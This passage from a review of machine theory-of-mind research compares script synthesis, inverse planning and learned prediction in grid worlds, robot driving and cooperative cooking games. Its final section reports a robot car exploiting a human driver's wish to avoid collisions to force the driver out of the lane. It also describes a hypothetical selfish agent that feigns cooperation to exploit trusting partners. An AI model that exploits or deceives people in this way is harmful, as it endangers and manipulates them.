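| People, several steps ahead | 33 | 18 | 16 |
| Household robots, next action | 54 | 33 | 5 |

Guessing at random among the grid world's six actions would score 17%, so the other two methods predicted people's actions hardly better than chance. The inverse planner also scored zero with two of the three language models. Random guesses would have scored higher, so the planner probably failed to produce usable answers, which makes the comparison weak evidence against inverse planning in general.

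ROTE takes time to write the programs, but they run quickly, so it predicts many steps much faster than the other language-model methods. The programs can also transfer. Those it wrote after observing an actor for 20 steps in one grid predicted the actor's behaviour in a new grid better than the other methods did.

Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicted people's next actions about as well as other people overall. It did better than human predictors on repetitive tasks, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down. Human predictors were much better on goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and on some routines, such as patrolling clockwise. In one of the paper's examples, the language model described a patrolling actor as exploring at random.

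### What scripts mean for the critics

Critics such as Cuzzolin and colleagues object to systems that predict future behaviour from past behaviour without representing what the actor wants. Jha and colleagues' work challenges this objection more directly than ToMnet does. If much everyday behaviour follows scripts, the actor's present desires may add little to a prediction, and an observer that always looks for them may do unnecessary work or attribute desires the actor doesn't have. Scripts also partly meet the critics' demand for explanations. Anyone who can read code can see why a program predicts that a person will wait at a red light, and can change the light to see what the program would then predict.

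However, the experiments don't establish how much of the everyday behaviour of pedestrians or colleagues is scripted, because the ten people whose actions ROTE predicted had been asked to act out the ten scripts. The results show that ROTE can often recognise a script when someone is following one.

A script can also fail when something unusual happens. A program for walking to school would keep the children on the pavement when the ice-cream van appeared, unless it contained a line about vans. A language model might add that line, but only because it has learned from human writing what children like.

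Jha and colleagues found some evidence that rigid scripts are less suitable when an actor faces uncertainty. In the household simulator, where the robots could see only part of the home, they required ROTE to write out a fixed set of internal states and the transitions between them. With the main language model, this lowered accuracy from 54% to 44%. They suggest inverse planning may suit such situations better. With Llama 3.1, however, the same requirement raised accuracy from 44% to 51%, though these estimates were less precise.

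Programs and desires can also overlap. Three of the ten scripts used a search algorithm to plan a route. A program that finds the nearest blue block, walks to it and picks it up has a goal, even if no variable is named "desire". Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, inferring a program's internal states may amount to inferring beliefs. They have not tested whether the programs resemble the way people reason about one another. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses programs to explain people's mistakes on visual puzzles. A language model edits the correct solution to a puzzle until it reproduces a person's wrong answer. This produced 8,246 different programs.

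Other researchers put mental states directly into the code. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes that a programming language called memo, which has commands for choosing, observing and thinking about what someone else will choose, is a model of people's Theory of Mind. In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know where he works. She assumes that he favors good bars near his office, with probabilities given by the exponential weighting of the Boltzmann formula. If she finds him at one bar, she updates her belief about his workplace and uses it to choose where to look the next day. A script that sent Zoe back to the same bar might work as well for a while, but if that bar closed, only her belief about Ali's workplace would suggest where to try next.

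## Which approach helps when agents must act together

A car merging into traffic affects how the driver behind it acts, unlike an observer who only watches. The car therefore has to predict how that driver will respond to each move it might make.

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways for a robot car to interact with a human driver (HRI is human-robot interaction). The robot starts behind a simulated driver who plans five steps ahead. The driver's reward function favours keeping away from the other car, staying in the middle of the lane, moving forward, avoiding harsh manoeuvres and staying on the road. The robot's reward function is similar but puts ten times as much weight on moving forward. The robot does best by edging out slightly and getting the driver to make room.

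Two of the methods plan by predicting the driver's response:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\;\mathcal R_R\big(x,\,u_R,\,\hat u_H(x,u_R)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_R$ is a possible plan for the robot, $\hat u_H$ is the driver's predicted response and $\mathcal R_R$ is the robot's total reward.

- The reward-inferring planner uses IRL to learn the driver's reward function from recordings of the driver near another car. It then works out which response would be best for the driver.
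- The black-box planner uses a neural network to predict the response from the two cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. This is a direct mapping.
- The model-free learner makes no predictions about the driver. It learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

The reward-inferring planner earned the most reward and needed the least data when the driver behaved exactly as its model assumed. The black-box planner never learned to pass when it trained on the same recordings, probably because its own plans led to situations that the recordings didn't contain. It did almost as well when it also learned from its own drives, but it needed about 100 times as much data. The model-free learner needed far more data still and did worse. Learning from its own drives is also a problem in practice, because the robot has to share the road with people while its predictions are still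 poor.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in ways that violated the reward-inferring planner's assumptions. They compared this planner with the black-box planner that learned from its own drives.

| Change to the driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots, swerves early, or dislikes cars in the blind spot | Reward-inferring planner stays ahead |
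| Can't steer or accelerate as hard | Both earn less, reward-inferring planner stays ahead |
| Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black-box planner overtakes after 900 samples |
| Plans only one step ahead | Black-box planner overtakes after 500 samples |
| Panics and stops when a car comes close behind | Black-box planner does much better |

The first row is weak evidence that the reward-inferring planner is robust, because a robot overtaking from behind is rarely in the driver's blind spot. The panicking driver is a better test. The reward-inferring planner barely got past the stopped car, while the black-box planner changed lanes and passed at full speed.

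When both planners were trained on the original driver and then tested with a changed one, the reward-inferring planner did better every time. A partly wrong theory of the driver was more useful than a network trained on a different driver, but less useful than a network trained on enough data from the same driver.

### A merge that the robot never tries

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues later found that most wrong predictions in this task still led to the right plan, because they had the driver moving out of the robot's lane. In a later revision of the paper, they replaced the task with one in which predictions matter more. The robot is now ahead of the human driver, and two trucks block the middle and right lanes in front of the robot. Its best plan is to merge left in front of the driver, who will slow down to let it in.

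The researchers first trained both planners on recordings of the driver alone on the road. The reward-inferring planner merged from the start, because its model assumed that drivers avoid collisions. The black-box planner had no examples of the driver reacting to anyone, so it waited for the driver to pass. Learning from its own drives did not help, because it never tried the merge and so collected no examples of the driver making room. It caught up only when the researchers gave it data from a robot that already followed the best policy, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-inferring planner.

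In this task the black-box planner never outperformed the reward-inferring planner, even when the assumptions about the driver were wrong. This was partly luck. One simulated driver aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot, and the reward-inferring planner wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and the mistake led it into a merge that helped it later. Swamy and colleagues still expect black-box planners to perform better in general, given enough data of the right kind.

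Both versions report that assuming a reward function helps when data are scarce. Their findings differ when data are plentiful, and neither involved real drivers.

### When the actor is also modelling the observer

A driver's reaction to a merging robot depends partly on what the driver expects the robot to do.

| | Robot waits | Robot merges |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | −1 | −1 |
| Driver keeps going | 0 | −10 |

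If the driver thinks the robot will merge with probability $q$, keeping going has an expected loss of $10q$ and slowing down has a loss of 1. The driver therefore slows down when $q$ is above 0.1.

Suppose the robot has merged in half of its past encounters. Local drivers know this, so they always slow down, and a network trained on these encounters learns that drivers slow down near the robot. The robot's engineers then make it more polite, so it merges only 5% of the time. Drivers notice that their average penalty for keeping going is now only 0.5, so they stop slowing down. The network still predicts that they will slow down, so the next time the robot merges, it nearly causes a crash. The network's predictions were correct for the drivers it trained on, who were reacting to the robot's earlier behavior.

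An observer that knew the drivers' payoffs could predict this change, but only if it also tracked what drivers believe about the robot. Choudhury and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the driver knows the robot's plan, which they admit is a very strong assumption. A network might also predict the change if it had trained with robots that behaved in many different ways and had access to each driver's past experience.

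The driver may also consider what the robot expects drivers to do. Most models stop after one or two steps of this reasoning, and a partner may take none. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how many steps its partner takes. One version of the agent played a cooking game with a simple planning program and put 93% of the weight on the possibility that its partner did not reason about other minds at all.

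### Dividing the work in a kitchen

That game was a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Researchers often use it to study cooperation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used their own version in *Too many cooks* to test a method called Bayesian Delegation. The cooks cannot communicate and have 100 time steps to prepare a dish. Each cook must work out who is doing which sub-task, such as chopping the tomato or fetching a plate.

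With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four possible allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same thing. Each cook computes the probability of every allocation $k$ from the history $H$ of what everyone has done:

$$P(k\mid H)\propto P(k)\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,k),\qquad P(a_t\mid s_t,k)\propto\prod_i\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{k(i)}(s_t,a_{i,t})\big).$$

Here $k(i)$ is the sub-task that allocation $k$ assigns to cook $i$, and $Q$ measures how much an action helps to complete that sub-task. This is inverse planning with the Boltzmann formula, applied to the whole team. The prior $P(k)$ is higher for allocations whose sub-tasks the cooks can finish quickly. Each cook then does its part of the most probable allocation.

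The table gives the average number of steps over three dishes and three kitchens.

| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but no learning from what others do | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Learning, but all allocations equally likely at first | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Cooks never share a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each cook does whatever it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 |

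Much of the benefit comes from the prior. Cooks that started with the same prior but ignored one another's behaviour took only 6% more steps in pairs than cooks that learned from it, though 20% more in threes. Inference mattered most when a counter divided the kitchen and the cooks had to agree on the order for assembling a salad. Cooks that did not learn often got stuck because each was holding an item and one of them had to put theirs down.

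Bayesian Delegation also worked with unfamiliar partners that used the other methods. It averaged 48.3 steps, but the version with equal starting probabilities did about as well, with 48.8. In another experiment, 45 people watched pairs of cooks and judged what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the alternatives did, though none of these people cooked with it. Wang and colleagues had no trained network to compare it with, because standard deep reinforcement learning never learned the full recipes with the computing power they had.

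### Training with models of human partners

Programs have become very strong at games like Go by playing against themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this may not work for cooperation. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one of the paper's cooperative examples, an agent makes a move that will earn both players 8 if its partner replies correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

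Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 pairs of people making onion soup in each of five *Overcooked* kitchens. They trained a direct-mapping network on half of the data to imitate the players, and then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this network as its partner.

Sixty people then played, each with one of three agents. In three of the kitchens, the agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the two agents trained only with other programs. In the other two, it scored about as well as the better of them. The overall difference was statistically significant. The imitation was a poor model of people in two kitchens, and Carroll and colleagues think this limited the agent's performance there.

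The other agents had learned habits that suited only partners like themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they always went round in one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably raised the agents' scores. The imitation did not learn during a game, so the agent that trained with it could not learn that partners can adapt.

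A direct mapping was therefore enough to make an agent a better partner. Carroll and colleagues did not test whether a partner model with explicit goals would have been better still. The imitation may have helped by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations rather than by resembling people. The researchers think this is unlikely but do not rule it out.

Training an agent with varied partners can work well. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the 25 people who played with this agent scored higher on average than people do with an expert human partner ($p=0.045$).

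But variety in how partners work is not enough if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with partners who all aimed for the highest score put onions in the tomato soup, which made it worthless. The paper's solution is to train the agent with partners who have different preferences, so it can learn to accommodate those preferences without a variable that represents them.

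### Recent work with human partners

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent with real people in five kitchens. One version predicted the person's behaviour and chose its own actions accordingly. For example, if it predicted that the person would deliver the finished soup, it could start on the onions for the next one. This version had the highest average score in every kitchen and a version without prediction had the lowest, though not every difference was statistically significant. These results are good evidence that predicting a partner's behaviour helps, but the agent may not need to know what the partner wants.

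Learned summaries of a partner can help too. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language model to represent its partner's reasoning in embeddings like ToMnet's. This training raised the model's average *Overcooked* score by 12 points and its share of successful negotiations from 62% to 71%. The partners were other language models, not people.

A high team score doesn't always mean that the partners cooperated. In a study from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people gradually improved at a cooking task as they worked out a shared strategy, while pairs of one person and one agent scored about the same throughout. The agent could do most of the cooking alone, which hid any improvement by the person. *NestRL* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the ingredients so that no cook can finish a dish without help.

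### Inferring what each member of a team wants

An observer may want to infer each team member's goals while the members are still working out one another's. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) studies this problem in a simulated search-and-rescue team. A medic and an explorer look for victims, the medic treats them, and both must be present to evacuate anyone.

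The method starts with a list of reward functions that a teammate might have. At each step of the recordings, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each member would have concluded about the other so far. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL to one member at a time, assuming that the member was responding to a teammate of the inferred kind.

The table shows the medic's largest reward weights. In the last column, the true reward function was not on the list of candidates.

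| The medic's reward for | True weight | Inferred, teammate's reward known | Inferred, teammate's reward also inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating a victim | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Treating a victim | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The last two columns are similar, so having to infer the teammate's reward reduced accuracy only slightly. But both columns are far from the true weights. The method gave waiting about as much weight as evacuating. It seems to have treated waiting as a goal in itself, probably because the medic often has to wait for the explorer before an evacuation.

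The inferred rewards still reproduced the medic's behaviour fairly well, scoring 4.5 on a measure of difference from the recorded behaviour. The true rewards scored 2.4 rather than zero because of randomness, and rewards with the opposite signs scored 30.6. When the method assumed that each teammate wanted the opposite of what it really wanted, the inferred weights never settled, so a bad enough mistake about one member's goals can make it impossible to infer the other's. The method did about as well when the simulated teammates started out uncertain about each other, but Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath have yet to test it on people.

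### Cooperating with those who cooperate

The cooks all share one reward. People often have to cooperate when helping costs them something, and then they need to know whether the other person would do the same for them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent for such situations, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

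$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\,B_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is another player's, and $B_{ij}$ is its probability that player $j$ is also a Reciprocator. It values others' payoffs only to the extent that it thinks they value payoffs in the same way.

In the paper's simplest game, a player can pay 1 to give the other player 3, or keep the money. A Reciprocator gives when $3B-1>0$, that is, when $B$ is above one third, where $B$ is the probability it assigns to the other player being a Reciprocator too. It starts with $B=0.5$, so it gives at first. The rest of its prior is split between selfish players, who never give, and altruists, who always do.

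Now suppose that Bob is a Reciprocator and Alice keeps her money on the first move. If mistakes are rare, Bob concludes that she is selfish, and he stops giving. But suppose Bob had kept his own money first, by accident. A Reciprocator in Alice's place would have thought Bob selfish and kept hers too. Her choice now rules out only the altruist, so the probability that she is a Reciprocator is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.25}\approx0.67,$$

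and Bob goes on to give. The same action by Alice is evidence of selfishness in one case and of fairness in the other. Bob can tell the difference only by considering what she believed about him.

This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having Bob assume that Alice's beliefs about him are those of an outsider who saw everything the two saw together. Bayesian Delegation uses a similar shortcut, in which each cook infers even its own role from what everyone has seen.

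Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten players, who tended to copy the types that earned the most. Every interaction had different options and payoffs. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings per pair, they beat selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

They also did well when each pair met only once but everybody could watch. There they could tolerate mistakes in more than 20% of actions, but selfish players won once 7.5% of observations were wrong. This sensitivity to wrong observations makes sense because the shortcut assumes that everybody saw the same thing.

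The Reciprocator also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The usual strategies are simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The cooperative rules broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Reciprocator still did best at error rates of 20–30%. It could treat a trusted partner's isolated refusal to cooperate as an accident.

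These results show that inferring others' motives can be better than following a simple rule, but not that it is better than using a trained network, because none took part. The Reciprocator also had an advantage because its prior included every type of player in the competition.

### Using inferred goals against people

An agent that knows what people want can exploit them. Choudhury and colleagues programmed their robot to maximise only its own reward. When it had a perfect model of the driver, it took advantage of the driver's wish to avoid a collision and forced the driver out of the centre lane while hardly leaving its own course. The black-box planner predicted the driver less well and pushed the driver aside less, though with enough data on the short-sighted driver it learned to do the same. Choudhury and colleagues do not recommend such driving, and they note that a different reward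 could encourage courtesy.

The Reciprocator has some protection against exploitation because it stops valuing the payoffs of players who seem selfish. It did well even against extortion strategies, which are designed to earn more than a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But a selfish player who knew how Reciprocators work could cooperate until they valued its payoffs, then stop when it had the most to gain. The simulations did not test this deception because their selfish players considered only the payoff of the current move.
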